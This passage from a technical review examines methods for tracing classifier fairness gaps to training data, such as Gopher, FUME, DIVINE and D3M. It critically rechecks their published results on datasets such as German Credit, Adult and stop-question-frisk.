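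They attribute the small effects to the size of the dataset, since a small fraction of more than 100,000 rows is unlikely to cause much of the bias. Across their five datasets, the largest reduction does get smaller as the number of people grows, if one leaves out the deletion of all women from SQF:

| Dataset | People | Largest reduction, 5% to 15% support |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 97.79% |
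| MEPS | 11,081 | 80.75% |
| Adult | 45,222 | 51.89% |
| SQF, without the subset of all women | 72,546 | 39.95% |
| ACS Income | 139,833 | 27.32% |

A 5% subset has the same weight in training whether the dataset is large or small, so size alone does not explain why the effects differ. The datasets also differ in their attributes and labels, and chance can produce larger effects when there are fewer people.

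On MEPS, deleting any one of the four overlapping groups of cancer patients that FUME found closes 71% to 81% of the gap. The fifth subset is unemployed people with health insurance (10.73%, 76.01%). Surve and Pradhan note that cancer patients routinely use a lot of medical care, and they report that high expenditure in these subsets was "invariably related to the protected group".

This reading is hard to reconcile with the result. High use of care is the favourable label in this dataset, and the privileged group receives it about twice as often. If most of the cancer patients with high use were in the protected group, deleting them would remove favourable labels from that group and should widen the gap. The result would make more sense if most of them were in the privileged group, but the paper doesn't report how many were in each group.

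### Changing the fairness measure

Surve and Pradhan repeated the search with FairDebugger for predictive parity and equalized odds. The best subset for each measure, and the share of the gap it closes, are as follows:

| Dataset | Statistical parity | Predictive parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Checking account below 0 DM, many dependants: 97.79% | Older people in management or highly qualified jobs: 25.28% | Large loan, checking account below 0 DM: 100% |
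| Adult | Men with a bachelor's degree: 51.89% | Women with a bachelor's degree: 2.32% | Married people in executive or managerial jobs: 95.86% |
| SQF | Women: 100% | Women: 100% | Women: 100% |

On German Credit and Adult, no subset appears in the top five for more than one fairness measure, so deleting the best subset for statistical parity may not shrink the other gaps. The best subset FairDebugger found for predictive parity on Adult contains 5.04% of the data, but removing it closes only 2.32% of the gap.

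SQF looks like an exception, because deleting the women closes all three gaps completely. This is suspicious, since a useful classifier can't satisfy all three measures when the base rates differ. Let $b_1$ and $b_0$ be the proportions of white and Black people in the held-out data who were not frisked. Let $t$ be the rate of "not frisked" predictions among people who were not frisked, and $f$ the rate among those who were. Under equalized odds, $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups. Statistical parity then requires

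$$t\,b_1 + f(1-b_1) = t\,b_0 + f(1-b_0), \quad\text{or}\quad (t-f)(b_1-b_0)=0$$

The base rates in SQF differ (38.3% and 30.2%), so $t$ must equal $f$, meaning the predictions are unrelated to whether people were frisked. A prediction of "not frisked" would then be right 38.3% of the time for white people and 30.2% for Black people, a predictive parity gap of about 8 points. The classifier can avoid this gap only by never predicting "not frisked", in which case predictive parity is undefined and software often reports zero for both groups.

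The retrained forest therefore probably predicted that everyone would be frisked. If the equalized odds score averages positive and negative differences, they could instead have cancelled out, but only if the forest's "not frisked" predictions were right about 21% of the time, less often than random guesses. Predicting "frisked" for everyone would be right for about 65% of people, and the published loss of accuracy is 1.78%, so the original forest would have been right for about 66%.

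In the example of the 20 past loans, one deletion closed the gap because the classifier then refused everybody. Deleting the women from SQF may likewise have made the forest give everyone the same prediction. If so, the 100% reduction doesn't show that women's records caused the racial disparity.

### Comparison with simpler methods

Pradhan and colleagues compare Gopher's patterns with those of FO-tree, whose trees for German Credit differed between two software libraries. With PyTorch, FO-tree's top two patterns agreed with Gopher's. With scikit-learn, all three patterns were different and had four conditions each. The first covered 6.13% of the data, and removing it closed 32.3% of the gap. The second covered 5.63% and closed 33.1%, and the third covered 12.9% and closed 8%.

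Gopher's best pattern on German Credit clearly beats these. Its interestingness is 11.0, and the best of FO-tree's scikit-learn patterns scores 5.9. On the other datasets, the published figures favour FO-tree's best pattern:

| Dataset | Gopher's best pattern: support, reduction, interestingness | FO-tree's best pattern: support, reduction, interestingness |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.27%, 11.01%, 1.76 | 5.9%, 11%, 1.86 |
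| SQF | 16.89%, 25.6%, 1.52 | 13.2%, 27%, 2.05 |

On Adult, two of FO-tree's three patterns had higher support and lower influence than Gopher's. Pradhan and colleagues describe FO-tree's patterns in general this way, but the third has lower support than any of Gopher's patterns and removes almost as much of the gap as Gopher's second. On SQF, FO-tree's best pattern describes white people who were not thin, were stopped outside, and did not fit a relevant description. Gopher's best pattern describes Black people in otherwise similar circumstances. FO-tree's other two patterns were worse, and one of them closed only 0.15% of the gap. So Gopher returned more consistent lists, but its slower search didn't always find the best pattern.

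FUME's baseline deletes everyone in the protected group with an unfavourable label. On German Credit, this removes 14.75% of the data and 85.5% of the gap. FUME's top subset removes more of the gap with about a third as many rows. On MEPS, the baseline removes 55.8% of the data and 72.2% of the gap.

The published shares of data that the baseline deletes from Adult and SQF don't match its description. In Surve and Pradhan's dataset summary, women make up 32.5% of Adult and 88.65% of them have the unfavourable label, so the baseline should delete 28.8% of the data rather than the published 40.34%. On SQF it should delete 25.1%, compared with the published 44.8%. Swapping the sizes of the two racial groups gives 44.7%, so the summary may list the wrong group as protected. The published figures for German Credit and MEPS roughly match the description.

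On SQF, the baseline reversed the gap, which is easier to explain than the improvements elsewhere. The deletion leaves only favourable labels in the protected group, so a model that uses group membership should start to favour that group. On German Credit, for example, all the remaining younger people have good credit labels, compared with 74% of the older ones. Surve and Pradhan don't explain why the forest's gap shrank on this dataset instead of reversing. FUME's subsets beat the baseline, but this is not a demanding test because the baseline is bound to overcorrect the labels.

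### Do FUME's diagnostics explain the reductions?

Surve and Pradhan use two diagnostics to judge whether a subset makes sense as an explanation. The first compares the base rates of the privileged and protected groups within the subset. If the privileged group's rate is higher, a reasonably accurate model will learn this difference, and deleting the subset should weaken the learned difference. The second measures how much the model relies on each attribute by shuffling the attribute's values among people and checking how much worse the predictions become. If shuffling the sensitive attribute harms predictions less after the subset is deleted, they conclude that the model relies on that attribute less.

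FUME's top pattern on German Credit passes the base-rate check. Among people with a checking account below zero and many dependants, 70% of the older ones and 57% of the younger ones have good credit labels, a difference of 13 points. But the dataset as a whole already has a difference of 10.2 points. If the subset contains 5% of each age group, the difference in the remaining data is

$$\frac{10.2 - 0.05 \times 13}{0.95} \approx 10.05 \text{ points}$$

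The deletion barely changes the labels' relationship with age. Even if everyone in the subset were young, the age difference in the labels would fall only to about 9.2 points. Yet the gap in the forest's predictions fell by 97.79%.

FUME's second pattern, skilled employees with savings of 100 to 500 DM, is a worse fit. Its difference in base rates is 8.1 points, less than in the whole dataset, so deleting a proportional share of each age group would widen the difference in the remaining labels to about 10.4 points. Yet the forest's gap fell by 95.58%. One would also expect a higher base rate for the privileged group in most subsets of this dataset, including random ones, so this property doesn't distinguish the influential subsets.

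The importance check seems to work better on Adult. Deleting the middle-aged sales workers lowered the importance of sex by 34.42% and the gap by 36.43%, and deleting the clerical workers gave almost the same figures. The two reductions don't match closely on the surveys. On MEPS, the importance of race fell by around 20.51%, while the gap fell by 71% to 81%. On ACS Income, the importance of sex fell by 6% on average, while the gap fell by 12% to 27%.

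Surve and Pradhan also cite changes in the importance of attributes other than the sensitive one. On ACS Income, they point to an average drop of 53.10% in the importance of race, although the gap is between men and women. For predictive parity on German Credit, the base-rate check failed for two of the subsets because the protected group had the higher base rate. They explained these subsets by a drop in the importance of being a divorced, separated or married woman, although the gap is between age groups. With 21 attributes, at least one was likely to change in a direction that fit their explanation.

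The check was certain to pass for the women in SQF. Deleting them leaves only men in the training data, so no tree can split on sex and the importance of sex must fall by 100%, whatever caused the racial gap. Base rates in this subset differ little between the racial groups, so they don't explain the gap either.

Other importance figures for this subset are harder to interpret. The importance of signs of a drug deal rose by 116.23%, but if the forest predicted "frisked" for everyone, shuffling an attribute would not change any predictions, and every importance would be zero. Surve and Pradhan may have calculated importance from different data or from probabilities instead of decisions. Counting the retrained forest's "not frisked" predictions would show whether it still distinguished between people. If it did, retraining with the women included but without the sex attribute would test whether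 the racial gap depends on sex.

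## What if individual examples are removed instead of describable groups?

Removing a pattern such as "women" from the stop-question-frisk data deletes every matching row, including rows that have no effect on the gap and rows that narrow it. A developer can keep those rows by scoring each training example separately and deleting the ones that contribute most to the gap, whether or not they have anything in common. Every pattern is also a set of rows, so removing the best set of a given size reduces the disparity at least as much as removing the best pattern of that size.

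Removing individual examples can close much more of the gap with fewer deletions. In the one-parameter model of the 20 past loans, 13 loans went to older borrowers who repaid or younger ones who defaulted, and deleting any six of these closes the gap. The best patterns that Gopher's search would find cover 12 loans, and deleting them closes only a sixth of it. However, all 13 loans have the same score, so the choice of six is arbitrary. From the list, the developer learns only that older borrowers repaid more often, which she already knew.

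### DIVINE and the Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife

Early scores for training examples measured their effect on a model's loss or accuracy. Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, applied the same technique to unfairness, which they define as the difference between two groups' true positive rates plus the difference between their true negative rates:

$$f = |\mathrm{TPR}_a - \mathrm{TPR}_b| + |\mathrm{TNR}_a - \mathrm{TNR}_b|$$

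The two kinds of score can identify different rows. In a toy example, Bhatt and colleagues added a deliberately misleading sixth point to a dataset of five, which raised unfairness from 0 to 1. The loss score ranked a correctly classified outlier first, while the unfairness score ranked the misleading point first.

On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, deleting the worst 10% of training rows cut unfairness by almost 70% and accuracy by only 2%. The interestingness would be about 7, but Bhatt and colleagues measured both changes on the training data, so the figures may not hold for new defendants.

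The COMPAS result comes from deleting the rows with the worst scores. DIVINE's own contribution is a selection rule that avoids near-copies. It chooses $m$ rows to maximise

$$\sum_{i \in S} I_i + \gamma\, R(S)$$

where $I_i$ is a row's score, $R(S)$ is higher when the selected rows differ more from each other, and $\gamma$ sets the importance of variety. The algorithm adds one row at a time, always the one that raises the total most.

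Bhatt and colleagues tried this on data about law students, with a model that predicts whether a student passes the first year. The eight rows with the worst scores were all students who passed despite low admission test results, and seven were men. The varied selection kept three of these students and added five women who had failed despite good grades and better test results. Gopher could not isolate these women because its patterns don't include the label, so a pattern for women with good grades and test results would also cover those who passed.

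Varied examples may also be easier to learn from. Bhatt and colleagues showed ten people ten training points each and asked them to draw the line where the model's prediction changes. The similarity between the drawn line and the true one (1 means the same direction) averaged 0.99 for the varied points and 0.39 for the highest-scoring ones. But the task was easy, with two-dimensional artificial data and a straight boundary.

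Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, skip the retraining. They calculate each training row's influence on the gap in a validation set, select the rows that widen it most, and shift the model's parameters as if those rows had been absent:

$$\theta_{\text{fair}} = \theta^* + c \sum_{i \in S} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_i, \theta^*)$$

Sattigeri and colleagues prove that, if the first-order estimate were exact, it would be best to drop every row that widens the gap. In the loan example, that means dropping all 13 loans that widen the gap, which would reduce the 30-point gap by an estimated 45.5 points. Retraining on the remaining seven loans would reverse the gap completely. In practice, they got better results from dropping a limited number of rows, chosen using the validation set.

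The method reduced the statistical parity gap on test data from 0.18 to 0.01 on Adult and from 0.22 to 0.01 on a newer census dataset about public health insurance. Sattigeri and colleagues associate these improvements with the 500 most influential rows, which would be between 2% and 3% of the Adult training data. A first-order estimate of deletion requires $c = 1/n$, but they approximate the Hessian in a way that leaves its scale uncertain, so they choose the scale that gives the smallest gap on the validation set. The edited model is fairer, but it may not resemble the model that retraining without the 500 rows would produce, so the experiment doesn't show that those rows cause almost the whole gap.

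Another test used a classifier that detects toxic online comments, built by adding a small trainable layer to BERT, a pretrained language model. The gap between comments annotated as concerning Muslims and all other comments fell from 0.246 to 0.011. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on harmless ones, fell from 58.4% to 57.1%. Guessing gives 50%, so the classifier wasn't very useful even before the removal.

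### How D3M selects examples

*Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to image classifiers and retrained them. Its method, D3M, is designed to raise accuracy for the group that the classifier handles worst. This differs from closing a gap between two groups, which can be done by making predictions worse for the better-off group.

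One of the tasks, CelebA-Age, is to predict from a photo whether a celebrity is young or old. The training set contains 40,000 photos of young women and old men but only 10,000 of young men and old women. A classifier can therefore do well on most training photos by using gender as a clue to age. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 56.7%.

D3M first estimates how each training photo affects the prediction for each held-out photo. It uses TRAK, a method that makes influence estimates feasible for large networks. TRAK multiplies each photo's gradient by a random matrix to compress it into a much shorter vector $g$. The effect of training photo $i$ on held-out photo $z$ is then

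$$\tau_i(z) = g(z)^\top \Big(\sum_j g(z_j)\, g(z_j)^\top\Big)^{-1} g(z_i)\,(1-p_i)$$

The middle matrix replaces the Hessian and is small enough to invert. The last factor contains $p_i$, the probability the model assigns to the training photo's label, so photos the model already fits confidently get scores near zero. Jain and colleagues print this factor with the held-out photo's probability instead. This is probably a mistake, because the factor comes from the training photo's loss. They average the scores over 100 trained models to reduce random variation.

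The next step is to average $\tau_i(z)$ over the held-out photos in each group $G$, which gives a score $\tau_i(G)$ for the training photo's effect on that group. D3M combines these into one alignment score, in which groups with a higher loss $\ell_G$ count more:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_G e^{\ell_G}\, \tau_i(G)}{\sum_G e^{\ell_G}}$$

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.2 and get weights of 27% and 73%. A training photo that helps the first group by 0.3 and harms the second by 0.2 has an alignment score of about −0.07. With equal weights, its score would be +0.05.

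D3M deletes every photo with a negative alignment score and retrains the classifier. Like the greedy method that Hu and colleagues criticise, it adds up individual effects and ignores interactions between examples.

This procedure needs group labels for the held-out photos but not for the training photos. A variant called AUTO-D3M needs no group labels. It assumes that the model's predictions for a disadvantaged group depend on different training examples than its other predictions. For each class, AUTO-D3M stacks the TRAK scores of the held-out photos into a matrix and finds its first principal component, the direction in which the rows of scores vary most. It splits the photos by their position along this direction, putting 35% in the group that the classifier handles worse, and then applies D3M to the two groups.

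### D3M's results

Jain and colleagues tested both versions on four tasks. In CelebA-Blond, the classifier predicts hair colour, and 94% of the people labelled blond are women. Waterbirds asks whether a photo shows a land bird or a water bird, and most birds appear against the matching background. MultiNLI asks how two sentences relate, and pairs that contradict each other contain more negation words. The table shows the accuracy on the worst group:

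| Method | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| AUTO-D3M | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| D3M | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Deleting rows at random until the groups are equally large | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| GroupDRO, which trains for the worst group directly | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

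D3M beat random balancing on all four tasks and came close to or surpassed GroupDRO, although both of those methods require group labels for the whole training set. AUTO-D3M did nearly as well on most tasks. However, its MultiNLI result depended on human knowledge of the bias, because Jain and colleagues looked through the components and picked one that captured negation.

Balancing CelebA-Age means deleting 30,000 photos. Jain and colleagues report that D3M removed 2.4 times fewer, which would be 12,500, but elsewhere they give 10,000. Both figures may be right. They mention that deleting every photo with a negative score removes slightly more than the best number, so the best number could be 10,000 and the rule could delete 12,500. D3M removes 20% to 25% of the training data, more than the 15% limit in FUME's main experiments.

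With AUTO-D3M, the worst group's accuracy in CelebA-Age rose by 19 points, but the average over all four groups rose only from 78.0% to 80.1%. The average for the other three groups must therefore have fallen, from about 85% to about 81%.

### Scores that follow the wrong feature

If a classifier recognises water birds by the water, two photos of different birds on the sea can have similar gradients because of the background. A gradient-based attribution score may then rate one photo as important for the other, even though the birds have little in common. Shubham, Sastry and Ap (2026), in *An Efficient Subset Selection Strategy Using Text-Guided Data Attribution*, show that spurious features can influence such scores. Similarly, Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, find that widely used scores for selecting training data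 largely depend on spurious features and so fail to measure how important or difficult the relevant features are.

Shubham and colleagues reintroduce a description by deriving a short text about the bias from annotations of a small validation set. The annotations come from existing metadata or, if there is none, from a model that can describe images. They then delete training images that both match the text and have harmful attribution scores. Requiring both prevents an image from being deleted only because an unrelated feature gave it a harmful score. Retraining on the remaining images improved both average and worst-group accuracy, with better results than earlier methods based on attribution alone.

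### Removal tests on text

An early removal test on text used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words lie close together. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) trained embeddings on newspaper articles and measured whether words for science lie closer to male words, and words for the arts closer to female ones. It used an influence-based method to select the 10,000 documents, less than 1% of the collection, that contributed most to this bias in GloVe embeddings. Training another kind of embedding, word2vec, without these documents lowered its bias score from 1.35 to 0.11, so their effect evidently isn't limited to the model used to find them. According to *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021), the method's estimates also matched the effects of removal very closely. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to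 Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) also reduced bias in word embeddings, but it did so through further training that counteracts the harmful examples, so it doesn't show what deleting them would do.

Few such tests exist for large language models, and the closest ones change the data in other ways. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe direct interventions that tie bias to training data as limited. They went back to early training checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open language model, changed the pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions, and repeated a short stretch of training on the edited text. The model then showed less bias when deciding which profession a pronoun referred to, at both model sizes and for both stereotypically male and female professions. This is good evidence that these documents contribute to the bias, but Nadkarni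 and colleagues found them by searching for words, not by scoring their influence, and edited them instead of deleting them.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared models trained on 25 data mixtures, some of which leave out an entire source. Without Reddit, gender bias scores moved closer to neutral on two benchmarks, but race scores moved in opposite directions. They also compared ten smaller models that differed only in random seed. Bias scores for physical appearance varied by 19.44 percentage points on one benchmark, although overall bias varied much less. A developer who deletes a few documents and retrains once could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the deletion.

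It is also uncertain how well influence scores would identify the right documents. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, to confirm that the models learned it from those sentences. When they checked whether influence scores picked out the same sentences, the highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but some did not contain the construction or fact. The study didn't concern group bias. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods in language models, includes a task of filtering toxic and biased data. But none of these studies scores the individual documents behind a large language model's group bias, deletes the worst and retrains the model.

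### Rows or patterns?

Individual selection should remove more disparity per deleted row, mainly because it can separate rows that share attributes but have opposite effects. The published results don't measure this advantage well, since the tabular experiments used different models and fairness measures. The best direct comparison comes from Jain and colleagues. They averaged D3M's alignment scores over groups of CelebA-Age photos with the same label and one shared attribute, and then deleted the five groups with the worst averages:

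- young people with grey hair
- young people with blond hair
- old people with a five o'clock shadow
- old people with bushy eyebrows
- old people with sideburns

Retraining without these groups raised the worst group's accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%, while D3M raised it to 75.6%. Removing the groups defined by five short descriptions therefore achieved about 60% of D3M's improvement. Jain and colleagues don't report how many photos the groups contained, so the two methods can't be compared per deleted photo. They also chose the groups by average score instead of searching for the best combination, so a system like Gopher might have done better.

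The descriptions are far easier to read than a list of 10,000 photos. When Jain and colleagues looked at random examples from the worst groups, they found many wrong labels, such as "grey hair" for someone with platinum blond hair. Without the descriptions, they would have had to spot these errors among thousands of photos. But a description can also give a false sense of understanding. For example, "women" is easy to read, but it probably doesn't explain the racial gap in the stop-question-frisk data.

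Gopher and FUME depend on columns with meaningful names, which photos and documents usually lack. CelebA, unusually, has annotations for dozens of facial attributes, but a search can find only groups described by those attributes. Scoring individual examples requires only the model, the training examples and some held-out cases, and AUTO-D3M shows that even group labels aren't always necessary.

Given a list of rows, a reviewer can compare each record with its source and correct it, which is practical for a few dozen rows. With a pattern, she can investigate how the data was collected. For husbands in the Adult data, she could look up whether the survey recorded personal or household income. If it recorded household income, that would apply to every married person. She can also apply the pattern to next year's data, whereas a list of row numbers is useless once the rows change.

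Patterns are therefore better for tables with well-understood columns, when a person has to find out what went wrong and the fault probably affects a recognisable group. Selecting individual examples makes more sense for images and text, or when the harmful examples are scattered and the developer mainly wants a fairer model. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that deleting such examples might be too harsh. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses influence scores to reweight them instead.

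The two approaches can also be combined. FO-tree does this for tables by deriving its patterns from the scores of individual rows. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) scores groups of training examples directly, which is up to 10 to 50 times faster than scoring individual examples but less faithful. A developer could also use group descriptions to investigate the data and individual scores to decide which examples to delete.

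## Does a responsible subset mean that the data are wrong?

If deleting a subset shrinks the gap, the classifier's gap depends on those rows, but the rows may still be correct. Pradhan and colleagues list many faults that a pattern might point to, including measurement errors, selection bias and points planted by an attacker. A developer who wants to know what happened has four main possibilities to consider, which a lender's records can illustrate:

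- The labels are wrong, because a clerk entered repaid loans as defaults.
- An attribute is badly measured, because the application form misses some kinds of home ownership.
- The sample is skewed, because the bank lost the files of many borrowers who repaid.
- The records are accurate, and the two groups really did fare differently.

### How different faults produce the same gap

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, give formal models of skewed sampling and wrong labels. They assume that both groups have the same true base rate and that only the protected group's data are biased. Under-representation bias means that each of that group's favourable rows stays in the training data with probability $\beta$ and otherwise disappears. Labelling bias means that each of the group's favourable labels turns into an unfavourable one with probability $\nu$. If the true base rate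 is $b$, the recorded rates are

$$\frac{b\beta}{b\beta + 1 - b} \quad\text{(missing rows)}, \qquad b\,(1-\nu) \quad\text{(wrong labels)}$$

With $b = 1/2$, losing two thirds of the favourable rows ($\beta = 1/3$) and flipping half of the favourable labels ($\nu = 1/2$) both produce a recorded rate of 25%.

Suppose a lender's past borrowers are 90 homeowners and 90 renters from each of two groups. In both groups, two thirds of the homeowners and one third of the renters repaid. The algorithm considers each group separately and approves its homeowners if more than half of the past homeowners in that group repaid. It applies the same rule to renters.

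| Records | Homeowners: repaid, defaulted | Renters: repaid, defaulted | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged group | 60, 30 | 30, 60 | homeowners |
| Protected group, complete and correct | 60, 30 | 30, 60 | homeowners |
| Protected group, two thirds of the repayments missing | 20, 30 | 10, 60 | nobody |
| Protected group, half of the repayments entered as defaults | 30, 60 | 15, 75 | nobody |
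| Protected group, correct records of a group that repaid less often | 30, 60 | 15, 75 | nobody |

If half of the new applicants in each group own homes, the last three rows all lead to a statistical parity gap of 50 percentage points. The lender can close each gap by deleting some of the protected homeowners who defaulted, so the deleted subset has a responsibility of 1. When repayments are missing, 11 deletions are enough, and all 11 deleted records are correct. The other two cases each take 31 deletions. Half of the 60 recorded defaults among protected homeowners are false in one of these cases, and none are false in the other. Because the recorded numbers are identical, no score calculated from these data can distinguish the two cases.

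A badly measured attribute can create a gap even when the labels are correct and both groups repaid equally often. Suppose the form doesn't record jointly owned homes, so 60 of the 90 protected homeowners (40 repaid, 20 defaulted) appear as renters. The algorithm approves the 30 recorded homeowners but refuses the recorded renters, of whom 70 repaid and 80 defaulted. If new applicants fill in the same form, a sixth of the protected group gets a loan, compared with half of the privileged group.

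Missing rows do less harm when the attributes predict the outcome perfectly, though few real outcomes are this predictable. If every homeowner repaid and every renter defaulted, losing two thirds of the repayments would leave 30 protected homeowners who all repaid, and the algorithm would still approve them. Flipping more than half of their labels would make it refuse them.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, model wrong labels differently. They imagine someone who tries to label accurately but is biased, so the recorded labels stay as close to the truth as the bias allows. The probability of recording label $y$ for a person with attributes $x$ is then

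$$y_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x) \propto y_{\text{true}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda\, c(x,y)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bias and $c$ expresses the fairness measure. For statistical parity, $c$ is zero for an unfavourable label. For a favourable one, it has the same value for everyone in the protected group. The bias therefore multiplies the odds of a favourable label by the same factor throughout that group.

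Missing rows have this effect. In the lender's data, they divide the odds of repayment by three, from 2 to 2/3 for homeowners and from 1/2 to 1/6 for renters. So one paper's model of wrong labels and the other's model of missing rows can produce the same relationship between attributes and labels within the protected group. The only remaining clue is that the lender has 120 borrowers on file instead of 180, and she can recognise the shortage only if she knows how many there should be.

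Jiang and Nachum can estimate the bias only because they assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness measure. For statistical parity, they assume that both groups truly had the same rate of favourable outcomes. If applied to the last row of the table, their method would treat correct records as biased. Blum and Stangl also assume equal base rates, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic in some settings.

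### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors themselves. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, took census, credit and online comment data, treated the existing labels as correct, and flipped up to 30% of them at random. They measured the effect mainly by calibration error, which shows how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. They sorted predictions into ten bins $B_m$ by confidence and calculated

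$$\sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\,\big|$$

where $\mathrm{conf}$ is the average confidence in a bin and $\mathrm{acc}$ the share of correct predictions.

Adebayo and colleagues found that, for the same rate of wrong labels, the percentage change in calibration error was on average 1.5 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. Flipping 5% of the training labels caused significant changes for the smallest groups. Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels protected the larger group better. In an image dataset with a 30% minority, the majority's calibration stayed stable until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, while the minority's was sensitive even to low error rates. The study measured each group separately, so these results don't show how much the gap between groups changed.

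They also flipped labels in the test data while leaving the model unchanged. On an income task, flipping 10% of them changed the calibration error by at least 20%. Equal opportunity and predictive parity also depend on held-out labels, so errors in those labels can create a gap even if every training row is correct. Gopher or FUME would then search the training data for a cause that is in the held-out labels. Statistical parity doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use those labels.

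In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels and checked whether influence scores could find them. They trained a logistic regression, ranked the training rows by their influence on calibration error, and counted the flipped labels among the top 50. One score is the usual influence of a row's weight. The other estimates the effect of changing the row's label:

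$$-\nabla D(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_y \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z,\theta^*)$$

Here $D$ is the disparity measure. The paper reports that its approach was 10% to 40% better than the alternatives. Its appendix also gives the following scores, which are probably the shares of flipped labels among the top 50:

| Ranking by | Census data | Credit data | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of the row's label | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
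| Influence of the row's weight | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Training loss | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

If so, about half of the rows ranked most influential by weight had correct labels, even though the data contained many planted errors. This matters for Gopher because its estimates also come from changing rows' weights, not their labels.

The comparison with training loss is less convincing. A model usually fits wrong labels badly, so ranking by loss should find more errors than picking rows at random, which would find 10% to 30%. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that modern models memorise wrong labels. That could explain the result for a large neural network, but a logistic regression with a few dozen attributes can't memorise hundreds of thousands of rows.

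For logistic regression, the formula for label influence doesn't depend on a row's current label, because $\nabla_y \nabla_\theta \ell$ equals $-x$. Two people with identical attributes would get the same score even if only one had a wrong label. To separate them, the ranking must also account for the direction in which each label would flip.

Pradhan and colleagues planted a different kind of error using an anchoring attack, which adds false training points close to real ones to make the model less accurate or less fair. LocalOutlierFactor, a standard tool for finding unusual points, detected none of them because they resembled the real data. The researchers then grouped the training data into clusters of similar rows and ranked the clusters by their estimated second-order influence on the gap. The top two clusters contained almost 70% of the planted points.

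This is promising, but the paper doesn't report how many clusters there were or how much of the data the top two contained. Finding 70% of the planted points would be impressive if those two clusters held 10% of the data, but little better than chance if they held 60%.

The test also used clusters instead of patterns. A cluster can gather points that lie close together on all attributes, which suits an attack that places false points near real ones. A pattern with two or three conditions might split such a group or mix it with thousands of genuine rows. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test patterns either, and the errors from their random flips had no attributes in common, so a pattern search would have had nothing to find. So neither experiment shows how often a top pattern from Gopher or FUME contains faulty data.

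### Adult: whose income does the label describe?

Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Gopher correctly identifies sources of bias in datasets "where ground truth biases are well understood", a claim that can be checked against the datasets' histories. For the Adult dataset, they attribute the bias to the household incomes recorded for married people, and they call husbands with federal jobs and short working hours the major source of gender bias.

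The household-income claim seems to come from *Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018), which introduced HypDB, a system for explaining differences in database query results. After HypDB adjusted for attributes such as marital status and education, the gap between men's and women's rates of high income in Adult fell from 19 percentage points to about 2. Marital status accounted for most of the original gap. The paper explains that the income figure is adjusted gross income from tax forms, which depends on whether a couple files jointly and "could be household income". It concludes that nobody should use Adult to investigate gender discrimination. Pradhan and colleagues state as fact that the figure is household income.

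The documentation partly supports them. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)*, which describes a sister dataset from the same survey, notes that Adult's label came from adjusted gross income, while the sister dataset uses each person's total income. IPUMS, a project that distributes census and survey data, lists the survey's original variable for adjusted gross income in *UH_AGI_A1* and says its value comes from the head of the tax filing unit. If a couple files jointly, the figure covers both spouses, but it leaves out an adult child or a lodger who files separately, so "household income" is too broad a term. IPUMS also explains that the Census Bureau estimates adjusted gross income with a model that simulates tax returns, rather than taking it from real ones.

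Joint incomes raise the recorded incomes of husbands and wives alike, so they favour men only because Adult contains more married men than married women. A household survey should find roughly equal numbers of husbands and wives, so the imbalance probably arose when Adult's creator selected the records.

According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), the dataset includes only people over 16 with some working hours and an adjusted gross income above $100. The hours condition would have excluded more wives than husbands, since more wives had no paid work. The income condition may have excluded even more wives. If the survey file recorded a couple's income under the head of the filing unit and zero for the other spouse, the income condition would have removed the other spouse, usually the wife. The IPUMS description doesn't make clear whether the file did this. Either way, Adult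 seems to have both a badly measured income and a skewed sample.

The sister dataset uses personal income, so it offers a rough check on how much joint incomes matter. In OpenML's *Census-Income*, 14,600 of 143,510 males (10.2%) and 3,968 of 155,775 females (2.5%) are above $50,000. Males are four times as likely as females to be above the threshold, compared with 2.7 times in Adult. The ratios aren't directly comparable because the sister dataset includes children and people without jobs. But women make up only 21% of those above the threshold, so excluding these groups could close the gap only if women were about a fifth of everyone left. Women are almost a third of the people in Adult, even after its selective filtering.

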